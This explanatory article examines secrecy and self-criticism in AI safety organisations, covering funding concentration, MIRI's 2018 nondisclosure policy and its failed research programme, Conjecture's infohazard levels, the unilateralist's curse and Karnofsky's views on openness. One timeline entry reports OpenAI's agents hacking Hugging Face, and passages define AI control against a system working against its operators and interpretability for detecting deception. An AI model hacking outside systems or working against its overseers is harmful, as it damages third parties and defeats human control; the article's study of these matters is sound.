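# Secrecy and self-criticism in AI safety research organisations

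## Which organisations are meant, and what do they keep private?

AI safety research organisations, or "safety groups", are those whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of it. Some are charities, a few are start-ups, and some are teams inside the companies that build the most capable systems. They ask the public, donors and governments to trust their judgement about a technology that few outsiders can assess, and several have kept research, reasoning or failures private. Critics have objected to this combination since at least 2012. Many of them share the groups' fears about AI but complain that outsiders cannot tell whether the work helps.

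### The groups and their main funder

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on mathematical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2024 it turned mainly to warning the public and policymakers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a charity that has run workshops on reasoning since 2012. It is relevant here more because it shared offices with MIRI for years than because of any research of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for studying long-term risks, from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024.

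A younger set of groups works mostly on existing AI models. Redwood Research, a Berkeley charity, develops "AI control", which means ways of using an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. METR, also a charity, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and builds tests to measure it. Conjecture, a London start-up that opened in 2022, does alignment research and has investors to satisfy.

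The organisations also include the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their staff have better access to the newest models than most charities do, and they answer to an employer that also does capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more.

The charities depend on donations. The largest donor by a wide margin is Open Philanthropy, a funder rather than a safety group, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI safety grants began in 2015. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding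 (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Redwood is due to receive over $70 million across two years. Epoch AI's renewed grant is $68 million across three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their listed giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total (roughly 72 per cent) and $1 billion of the 2026 total (roughly 54 per cent).

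These shares are rough. Manifund describes many of its figures as best guesses, and its table counts some money twice because one listed funder gives to another. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Part of the fall from 72 to 54 per cent comes from $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, the 2026 share would be about 62 per cent. Moskovitz also funds the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he is paying for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round. Until then, the fund had been the investor Jaan Tallinn's vehicle.

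The field has very few people relative to the claims it makes. About a thousand people worked full time at safety groups and allied policy organisations in 2025. The 13 funders together have about 140 staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving, again by Manifund's estimates.

### Four things a group can withhold

Secrecy in these groups can cover research results, strategy and the reasons for decisions, staff and culture, or money and contracts. The case for secrecy is different for each.

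Organisations usually justify withholding research results by pointing to infohazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Safety groups are more likely to worry about capabilities externalities, where work done for safety unintentionally speeds up AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common example. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a way to make AI systems follow human preferences, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that when MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in 2018, it gave this kind of worry as its reason. Under the policy, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them.

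Not every unpublished result is dangerous, though. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford quotes a former OpenAI employee on the "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before release. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. This is one anonymous person's account, but it shows how commercial and safety motives can both keep results unpublished, with no way for an outsider to tell which was responsible.

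Strategy often stays private without anyone deciding that it should. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024 because many of the field's ideas, according to its introduction, "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Critics most often want a decision record: a dated note, written when a decision is made, of the options, the reasons, the expected results and what would change the decision. The date is important because reasons written down afterwards tend to fit whatever happened. Open Philanthropy once published something close to this outside AI. When it hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal programme in 2015, Berger recalls, it said publicly that he might lack the experience to succeed, so readers can now compare that worry with the result.

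Inquiries into conduct are the standard example of what organisations keep private about staff and culture. After an outside law firm reviewed the events around the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024 but kept the full report private. People may speak to such an inquiry only because they expect confidentiality, and those it concerns have a claim to privacy even when the findings clear them.

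In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November, according to Manifund, it had not published a list of recipients. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants, but the database omitted the Redwood grant and its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving had announced both grants elsewhere, but a total calculated from the database alone would have been wrong.

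A good reason for keeping one of these things private seldom applies to the others. The risk that a theorem might help someone build a more dangerous system is a reason to withhold the theorem, but not the budget, the number of staff who left, or the fact that a three-year programme produced less than its leaders had hoped. A group can protect the privacy of someone who complained about a manager and still publish the manager's research forecasts. It can also honour a donor's request for anonymity while publishing what the money was for.

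The separation is imperfect. An honest account of why a group dropped a line of research may reveal what the research was, and a large order for computing power hints at the experiment. In such cases the group can usually publish a shorter account, or let a trusted outsider read the full one. Contracts can also extend secrecy from one subject to others. For example, a non-disparagement clause forbids a person, in exchange for payment, to criticise an organisation on any subject, even if the criticism is true.

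### Why outsiders can check so little

Private reasoning would matter less if outsiders could judge these groups by their results. A malaria charity can count cases, but a safety group aims to lower the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If the disaster never comes, nobody will know how much the group contributed. In Berger's letter, Coefficient Giving claims to have saved more than 100,000 lives through its global health work. For AI safety, it gives evidence of the field's growth rather than of greater safety, citing grantees who went on to "field-defining work" and a training programme, MATS, that reports over 80 per cent of its alumni now working in the field.

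Peer review, the usual scientific check, is also limited. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a community forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where existing members admit people they trust. Neither has peer review in the academic sense. Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected other reasons in 2023. Researchers told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

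Peer review in computer science has flaws too. Ford describes overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT, and she credits the forums with detailed, good-faith discussion that moves faster than journals can. But forum commenters, though quick and often expert, mostly come from the same circle as the author, so an assumption that the whole circle shares may go unquestioned. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the stronger claim that the work has traditionally excluded the public by design. Krueger's list suggests that much of this exclusion was unintentional.

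Several readers rejected this picture in the comments under Ford's article. One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference, and pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to bring in academics. Another called the critique a few years out of date, since recruitment had moved well beyond the field's original community. Transformer printed no data with either comment. They may be right about recruitment, but insiders also complain of insularity, which was among the most common answers when the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked specialists what mistakes their movement had made. That sample was small and informal. Many respondents criticised MIRI, but the sample included nobody from MIRI because none of the staff the interviewer approached were available.

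In a field this small, the person best qualified to review a group's work is often a former colleague, a future employer or a fellow grantee. METR, for example, exists to test AI companies' models, and Ford notes that its founder and several of its researchers came from those companies, while other staff came from organisations that fund and recruit for the field. Her sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith, but this is hard to verify from outside, and the ties give everyone a reason to be polite.

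Because one funder, Coefficient Giving, dominates the field, a researcher who doubts a well-funded group's strategy may be doubting a decision by the same people who will read the researcher's next application. Press coverage has a similar problem, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as Ford's article discloses. The most useful public ledger of the field's money comes from Manifund, which is one of the funders listed in it. Coefficient Giving has also cut the number of people who must agree to a grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its stated reason for the change is urgency. Fast decisions are not necessarily worse, but they leave fewer people who could later explain or dispute why the money went where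 it did.

Self-examination usually takes the form of a postmortem, a written account of what happened in a failure, why, and what will change. Hospitals, airlines and software companies write them routinely. In September 2026, the head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds gave a partial one, saying that the year's process had caused confusion and delay, and that some applications had gone no further although evaluators had recommended them. A mistaken theory of how to make AI safe may never become as obvious as this failure, which involved specific dates and sums of money.

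### Main episodes, 2012 to 2026

- May 2012: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publishes a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advises donors against it.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, by then its head, joins OpenAI's board.
- November 2018: MIRI announces its nondisclosed-by-default policy.
- December 2020: MIRI reports that the main research push it began in 2017 has largely failed.
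- October 2021: Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, publishes allegations about the culture around MIRI and CFAR; people from both groups dispute parts of her account.
- July 2022: Conjecture publishes its internal policy on infohazards.
- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and with it a fund that had promised money to many safety groups.
- March to June 2023: Anonymous authors publish critiques of Redwood Research and then of Conjecture.
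- April 2024: The University of Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute.
- May 2024: Journalists reveal non-disparagement clauses in OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company says it will not enforce them.
- January 2025: Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of its mathematics test, FrontierMath.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
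- August 2026: Outside investigators, among them Redwood's chief scientist, report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

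## Why did some groups stop publishing their research, and what came of it?

MIRI's 2018 rule is the most useful case to study because MIRI gave its reasons at the start and later admitted that the research behind the rule had largely failed. OpenAI had begun to pull back slightly earlier, saying in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. But OpenAI still released its main results for some time afterwards, whereas MIRI made not publishing the default. Axios called MIRI's policy the most extreme response it had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work.

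Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the rule in a post that MIRI published on Thanksgiving Day. Colleagues wrote parts of it, and Soares endorsed the whole. MIRI would normally release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Researchers now had to make a case for publishing, whereas before, anyone who wanted to withhold something had to make the case for that. Soares said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, and did not claim that his reasoning would lead every rational reader to the same policy.

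### The research behind the rule

In 2017 MIRI started a research programme that was ambitious even by its own standards. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to a very large number of internal values to reduce the system's errors. Nobody designs the result by hand, so even the people who trained a system struggle to say how it works. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent but whose workings people could understand from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than any researchers had previously put into software. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and for the first time wanted to hire many engineers as well as mathematicians.

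Soares called the purpose of all this "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten, he could not understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he could, because he was able to learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had worked out. Soares thought people were still as confused about terms such as "optimisation" and "aiming", when applied to a very capable AI, as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

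Progress of this kind is hard to demonstrate, so the new programme would have been difficult to evaluate even if MIRI had published everything. MIRI's best-known result of the period was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Working AI researchers had no use for it, and Soares did not expect them to. He valued it because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. He also admitted that outsiders would have to judge the new programme mostly on abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them.

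### Soares's reasons

The first reason was urgency. MIRI's leaders thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. Explaining half-finished work to a wide audience takes time away from finishing it. Soares thought most research motivated by concern about AGI already served to persuade people or build up the field, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem.

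Soares also doubted that others would gain much from reading MIRI's research in its current state. He compared it, at best, to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could safely skip those notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. Soares wrote that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood what the papers were for, which he took as a sign that they were getting little out of them. It could equally be a sign that MIRI needed to write better papers, and he conceded elsewhere in the post that its senior staff had never been very good at explaining their work.

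The reason that attracted most attention was the risk of helping capabilities research, which Soares illustrated with two pieces of mathematics. The first was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers off, so an ordinary calculation of a square root gives an answer that is slightly wrong by an unknown amount. Interval arithmetic instead calculates a lower and an upper bound. For the square root of 2, it might return "between 1.4142 and 1.4143", and the true value is certain to lie in that range. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI ought to spread them as widely as possible, since they would help developers make AI safer without helping anyone make it more powerful.

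Probability theory is a different sort of discovery. Along with statistics, it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot by itself distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, publishing them might open up new lines of capabilities research that MIRI had not foreseen. Soares thought both outcomes were plausible and saw no reliable way to tell beforehand which to expect, so he concluded that MIRI should be slow, perhaps very slow, to release its work.

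One weakness of the comparison with probability theory is that image recognition took about three centuries to follow from it. An abstract insight can speed up capabilities only if people have time to develop it. Soares acknowledged this, writing that if the methods of 2018 were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would probably arrive too late to influence capabilities research at all. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little. Two of his main reasons therefore matter most in different circumstances, haste if AGI is near and the capabilities risk if it is far away. He could consistently hold both while uncertain about the timing, although they are unlikely both to apply at full strength.

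Soares's remaining reasons concerned the researchers' state of mind. People at MIRI knew that an alignment idea might one day help someone build a more powerful system, and Soares reported that many of them, himself included, had started to flinch away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. Participants in MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, said that they thought more freely and that their discussions ranged more widely. Soares compared this to start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate while their company is still secret, though he gave little weight to concentration alone.

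This argument does not depend on the ideas being dangerous. Even if an idea was harmless, the rule let a researcher share it with colleagues first and assess the danger later, before making it public. The only evidence for the argument was the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not compare what open and closed groups produced. Some former staff later described the effects of secrecy inside MIRI much less favourably.

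### The costs he accepted

Soares listed what the rule would cost:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and harder to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from MIRI's insights as they came.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
- Donors would see less of the work and so would find it harder to know whether it deserved support.
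- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and put a strain on relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to make up for some of the damage to recruitment, he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and he thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. He also noted that releasing a result late leaves others less time to build on it and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort finding it independently. MIRI had not adopted such a rule earlier because of these drawbacks, but by 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach, so they seemed acceptable. MIRI predicted "a significant net speed-up" in its research.

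That prediction was the closest the post came to a test of the policy, but MIRI gave no number or date and did not say what it would expect to see if the prediction was wrong.

### The donor's problem

Donors objected within weeks of the new policy. From 2016 to 2021, a forum author known as Larks wrote a long annual review of AI safety organisations for prospective donors, comparing what each had produced with what it had spent. Larks was well disposed towards MIRI, had once been a summer fellow there, and had donated to it for many years. In the December 2018 review, Larks found that MIRI had published very little that year and described the policy as very awkward to deal with.

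Larks saw problems with both funding secret research and refusing to fund it. A donor who gives money to anyone claiming to do important secret work will eventually fund a fraud or an organisation that does little. But refusing to fund secret work puts pressure on honest researchers to reveal dangerous information in order to pay their staff. MIRI might well have good reasons for not publishing, but a donor cannot tell from outside whether an organisation is silent for good reasons, because it has failed to produce anything worth publishing, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets.

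Larks considered how donors might deal with this secrecy. They could rely on the researchers' character, but Larks did not think that MIRI, or many other organisations, met the very high standard this would require. They could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous research. The most practical suggestion was that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, though Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Larks gave nothing to MIRI that year, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, but also because MIRI already had sizeable reserves and a larger budget than almost any comparable group.

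MIRI could afford to lose donors like this. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of the total. The harm that Soares had predicted fell mainly on small donors, who could no longer judge the work for themselves, and much less on MIRI's budget. Because most of the money now came from Open Philanthropy, the judgement of a few people there mattered more, and the public could not check that judgement either.

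In the 2020 review, Larks repeated that the policy had strong arguments in its favour but made MIRI very hard to evaluate. Larks listed a few public posts that seemed insightful, and noted that many of MIRI's researchers published little or nothing. Soon after the review came out, MIRI announced that its main research programme had failed, and Larks had to add a note. The review had contained no warning of the failure, although Larks had probably spent as much time trying to assess MIRI as almost anyone outside it. Larks stopped writing the reviews after 2021, and later explained that they had become a lot of somewhat painful work and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

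### What happened to the research

At the end of 2019 MIRI said that the programme was making steady progress, but that the concrete results so far were disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. Part of the reason was that he felt the work was going too slowly, given how difficult the problem was and how soon AGI might come. He did not know whether the team had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

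He did not consider secrecy as a possible cause. He also did not discuss whether the speed-up he predicted in 2018 had happened, or which drawbacks had turned out larger or smaller than he expected.

MIRI also said that it kept most of its other research private by default, and cautioned that its published work was not representative of the whole. Its public work in 2020 included two mathematical frameworks: Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Some staff from the failed programme left, some tried to rescue it and others moved to new experiments.

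MIRI became more pessimistic about research in general over the next few years. It now says that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly, and that by 2024 it considered such research extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI still does some alignment research, but describes it as a fairly small part of its activities.

### Did secrecy cause the failure, or hide it?

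The rule may have ruined the programme. Soares had promised faster research, then gave slow progress as a reason for abandoning the programme. He had also predicted that MIRI would lose outside criticism. Outside critics are well placed to notice a flaw in a theory, and such a flaw was one of his three possible explanations.

A cautious reviewer might not put much weight on MIRI's failure as evidence against secrecy. Soares meant that the research was too slow for the deadline he feared, and it could have missed that deadline even if it went faster in private than it would have in public. Attempts to replace the foundations of a whole field usually fail, whether public or private. MIRI also came to think that the rest of the field, which mostly worked in the open, was failing too. If that verdict is right, openness did not rescue the others, and a reader who distrusts it has some reason to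 doubt MIRI's account of its own programme as well.

A comparison within MIRI does not settle the matter either. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the older and mostly public work on the theory of agents a "slam dunk" at the time, and described a research push "of 2020/2021" as the right bet that nonetheless produced "(essentially) nothing". The dates do not quite fit the programme that began in 2017 and that MIRI gave up on in 2020, so the employee may have misremembered them or meant a later attempt. The projects also differed in much more than secrecy, since the push was large and speculative, while the theoretical work had years of earlier results to build on.

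Secrecy clearly hid the failure to some extent. MIRI announced this failure itself, two years after adopting the rule, with no sign that anyone had forced it to. But it does not appear to have published a technical account of what the team tried and where it got stuck. Without one, outsiders cannot choose between Soares's three explanations, and another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing that it had already failed.

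Most of the original reasons for secrecy also weaken when a project ends. There is no longer a team to distract, and no researchers who need privacy to brainstorm. Writing up a failure still takes time, which MIRI may prefer to spend on something else. The capabilities risk could also remain, since a method that fails to make AI safe might still help to make it powerful. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the work, so they are again in the position Larks described in 2018.

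MIRI's more public research could attract outside supporters because people were able to read some of it. In 2024, MIRI decided to stop housing its agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of agents. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) described writing an open letter against the decision because the research might be critical. After talking to the team, the commenter left the letter unpublished and began helping the researchers set up their own organisation. MIRI's secret programme could have had no such supporters, apart from anyone MIRI had briefed privately.

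### Whether the rule still applies

MIRI does not appear to have publicly repealed the rule or published any assessment of it. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser said that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research" years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, and did not say that it had stopped. MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are about policy and public communication and do not mention the rule.

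MIRI's policy of withholding research probably matters much less than it did, because MIRI now spends most of its effort on public warnings, which only work if people see them. It has published a bestselling book and a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI still does a small amount of technical research, but outsiders do not know which publication rule applies to it.

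The donors' objection, however, has outlasted the programme. MIRI had raised enough in 2020 and 2021 to go six years without a public fundraiser. When it held one in late 2025, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over recent years. The commenter wrote that secrecy might be reasonable when an organisation asks a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least disclose the hours spent on each dangerous project, broadly what kind of project it was, and whether it was still running.

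The employee replied that infohazards were not the reason MIRI lacked such a list. MIRI wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee thought that donors who preferred to pay for a specific, known product were legitimately hesitant and should give less to MIRI. This position is coherent, and venture capitalists would recognise it, though they eventually learn which of their companies failed. The argument is for flexibility and has nothing to do with dangerous information, but for most of the preceding years donors could not have told the two reasons apart.

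### Narrower rules at other groups

Conjecture published its infohazard policy in July 2022, less than a year after its founders had begun planning the company. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had helped start EleutherAI, an online collective that built AI models in the open and released them to anyone. He thought EleutherAI had handled dangerous information well under the circumstances, but that a community open to everyone could keep only a limited amount secret. Conjecture would control information more tightly, while EleutherAI carried on as before.

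The policy sorted information into three levels. Secret information was for named individuals only, private information could circulate within a defined group such as the company's staff, and anyone could share public information. Leahy said the aim was to make people share information deliberately, since nobody can take it back, rather than to make publication as difficult as possible. The policy was more precise than MIRI's rule because Conjecture's employees could know who was allowed to hear about a project, as well as whether it could appear on the internet. As with MIRI, though, outsiders could learn from the policy how the company would treat its secrets, but could not use it to check whether a secret deserved its label. As a company, Conjecture could also have commercial reasons to keep the same information private.

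In 2023 the disagreement widened to include interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Many safety researchers consider it one of the most promising ways to detect whether an AI system is deceiving its users. But engineers who understand a system better may also find ways to improve it, and there was at least one worrying example. In late 2022 the designers of H3, a type of language model meant to handle long texts more efficiently, tested their ideas on a task based on "induction heads", small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern it has seen before. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described these mechanisms earlier that year.

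In an essay that spring, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no single rule would fit the whole field. They proposed comparing how much a result would help alignment with how easily someone could use it to advance capabilities. Researchers would publish most work widely, but would first show riskier results to a few trusted people and organisations. Unlike MIRI's rule, this kept openness as the default for low-risk work. It still required someone to estimate what a discovery might lead to, which Soares had said was nearly impossible. His argument is much stronger for a new theory of optimisation than for a description of one small mechanism in an existing model, so both sides may have been right about their own kind of research.

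More recent restrictions have come mainly from AI companies, and their motives are mixed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on papers it considered strategically important to generative AI, largely to protect its competitive position. DeepMind responded that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A six-month delay is at least a rule that outsiders can understand, and unlike nondisclosure by default, it has a set end date.

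### When any one group can publish

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made the best-known theoretical argument for caution in a 2016 paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse. If several groups have made the same discovery, each can publish it, and will do so if it believes the benefits outweigh the harm. Even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, the discovery will become public as soon as the most optimistic group decides it is safe, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

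The numbers grow quickly. Take a result that is in fact harmful, and ten groups that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each group has a 90 per cent chance of correctly keeping quiet, and the chance that all ten do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. There is therefore a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

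With twenty groups, the chance that at least one releases the result is 88 per cent. If the groups take more care and halve their error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten groups releases it is still 40 per cent.

This probably overstates the risk, because it treats the groups' errors as independent. AI safety researchers read the same forums and share many assumptions, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single group. The real figure for ten groups with this error rate should lie between 10 and 65 per cent.

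Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that a group in this position give weight to the other groups' views, for example through discussion or a vote, rather than act on its own judgement alone. This is a weaker recommendation than permanent secrecy, and it only partly supports MIRI's rule. As far as anyone knows, no other group had MIRI's unpublished results and could have released them. The argument applies better to MIRI's own staff, any of whom might otherwise have misjudged the matter privately and posted something online.

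A strict rule can also produce the opposite error, suppressing harmless ideas. In its closed retreats, MIRI promised that ideas would go no further, except perhaps after a tedious process and with "everyone's active support". Suppose ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless idea dangerous. If any one of them can block it, the group will suppress it 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be far more accurate in both directions. The chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is roughly one in 7,000, provided their errors really are independent. But ten people would then have to see the result before anyone knew whether it was dangerous, and each of them might leak it.

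The calculation also leaves out independent rediscovery, which reduces what secrecy can achieve. If researchers elsewhere have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding the hidden result, the chance that they still haven't found it after three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, and the average delay is a little over three years. That delay could be useful if safety researchers used the time well, but it is much less valuable than a permanent secret. An organisation should therefore compare publishing now with someone else publishing in about three years, perhaps with less thought for safety.

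The unilateralist's curse is most severe when many groups have made the same discovery, because any one of them could publish it. But a discovery that ten groups have made cannot be very hard, and an eleventh group is probably close to making it, so nobody could have kept it secret for long. Hardly anyone besides MIRI was trying to replace gradient descent with something designed to be understood. MIRI's findings therefore had a good chance of staying secret, but there was also a good chance that other researchers would not learn why the approach had not worked.

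## Should a group publish its internal decisions and the reasons for them?

Unlike some research results, the reasons for choosing one project over another are rarely dangerous in themselves. The main arguments for keeping decisions private are that explaining them takes effort and that people behave differently when others are watching.

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case against openness, after starting out strongly favouring it. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he wrote a blog post accusing large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "mind-blowing arrogance". He spent the next decade publishing his own reasoning, first at GiveWell and then at Open Philanthropy, and became much less enthusiastic about openness. Neither organisation is a safety group, but most of what he learned applies to safety groups too.

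### What outsiders gain from published reasons

Donors can benefit from published reasons without reading most of them. Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, doubted that any reader checked most of GiveWell's claims. He thought readers would instead pick a claim that looked unlikely, follow the links and footnotes until they understood it, and judge from that how far to trust the rest. This spot-checking works only if the reader chooses the claim. An organisation that explains only a few of its decisions will probably pick the ones that make it look good.

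Recruits risk more than donors, since they may give a group several years of their careers. In *Some thoughts on public discourse* (2017), Karnofsky wrote that public writing had helped Open Philanthropy find people who shared its values and approach, and that these people could later become its best-informed critics. But a group that attracts people who already find its reasoning persuasive may become more insular.

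Publishing can also expose mistakes, though Karnofsky's experience was mixed. At GiveWell, he found that charities commenting on drafts often corrected him on important points, and he thought much of the time he spent on public writing went into checking his own thinking. But by 2017 he could think of hardly any cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised something new and changed his mind. The useful criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely and usually already had some relationship with Open Philanthropy.

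Karnofsky's experience is strong evidence against expecting much from public comment, because he had invited it for nearly ten years. But he was the judge of which comments were useful, and he conceded that some of the critics he had not learned from might have been right. He admitted that his attitude had changed partly because he had become an insider who could usually get the information he wanted in private. And a single comment from a stranger that exposes an insiders' blind spot could make up for a great many useless ones.

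His test leaves out what other people gained. Readers replied that Open Philanthropy's published research had been very valuable to them, and one said it had saved months of duplicated work. Another reader argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing while everyone else gains more.

Publishing reasons also lets people check them later against what happened. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher traces how safety researchers came to speed up AI capabilities. It relies heavily on public writing by Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had argued that investing more in language-model agents early would significantly slow progress later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. The former researcher thinks the enormous investment since then has discredited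 this kind of reasoning. Readers can compare this account with Christiano's published defence of his work on human feedback, which argues, among other things, that the work was not very important for ChatGPT.

Doing so also made him easier to criticise. The former researcher thanks him for recording his thinking in such detail, and acknowledges that others influenced events in ways that are harder to trace. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made an early case for building much larger models in a document that, by this account, he never released. If critics concentrate on whoever left the best records, organisations will learn to keep poorer records.

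A reason is testable only if the person giving it says what would count against it. Counterfactual arguments, which defend an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, are especially hard to test because the defender can always imagine a worse outcome. The former researcher therefore wants people to state the beliefs a decision depends on and to admit when events disprove them. Critics who ask for decision records want people to do this in writing.

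### Karnofsky's case against

Open Philanthropy published in-depth write-ups of most of its grants until September 2016, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why this would no longer be the default.

His first complaint was about time. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts explaining why reducing the risks of advanced AI was a good cause for a philanthropist, and many colleagues had worked on them too. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because his view rested on long conversations with specialists in several fields. As Open Philanthropy's reasons became more complicated, they took longer to explain, and outsiders could do less with a partial explanation. Programme officers had also stopped writing one document for both colleagues and the public,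 so every public write-up was now extra work.

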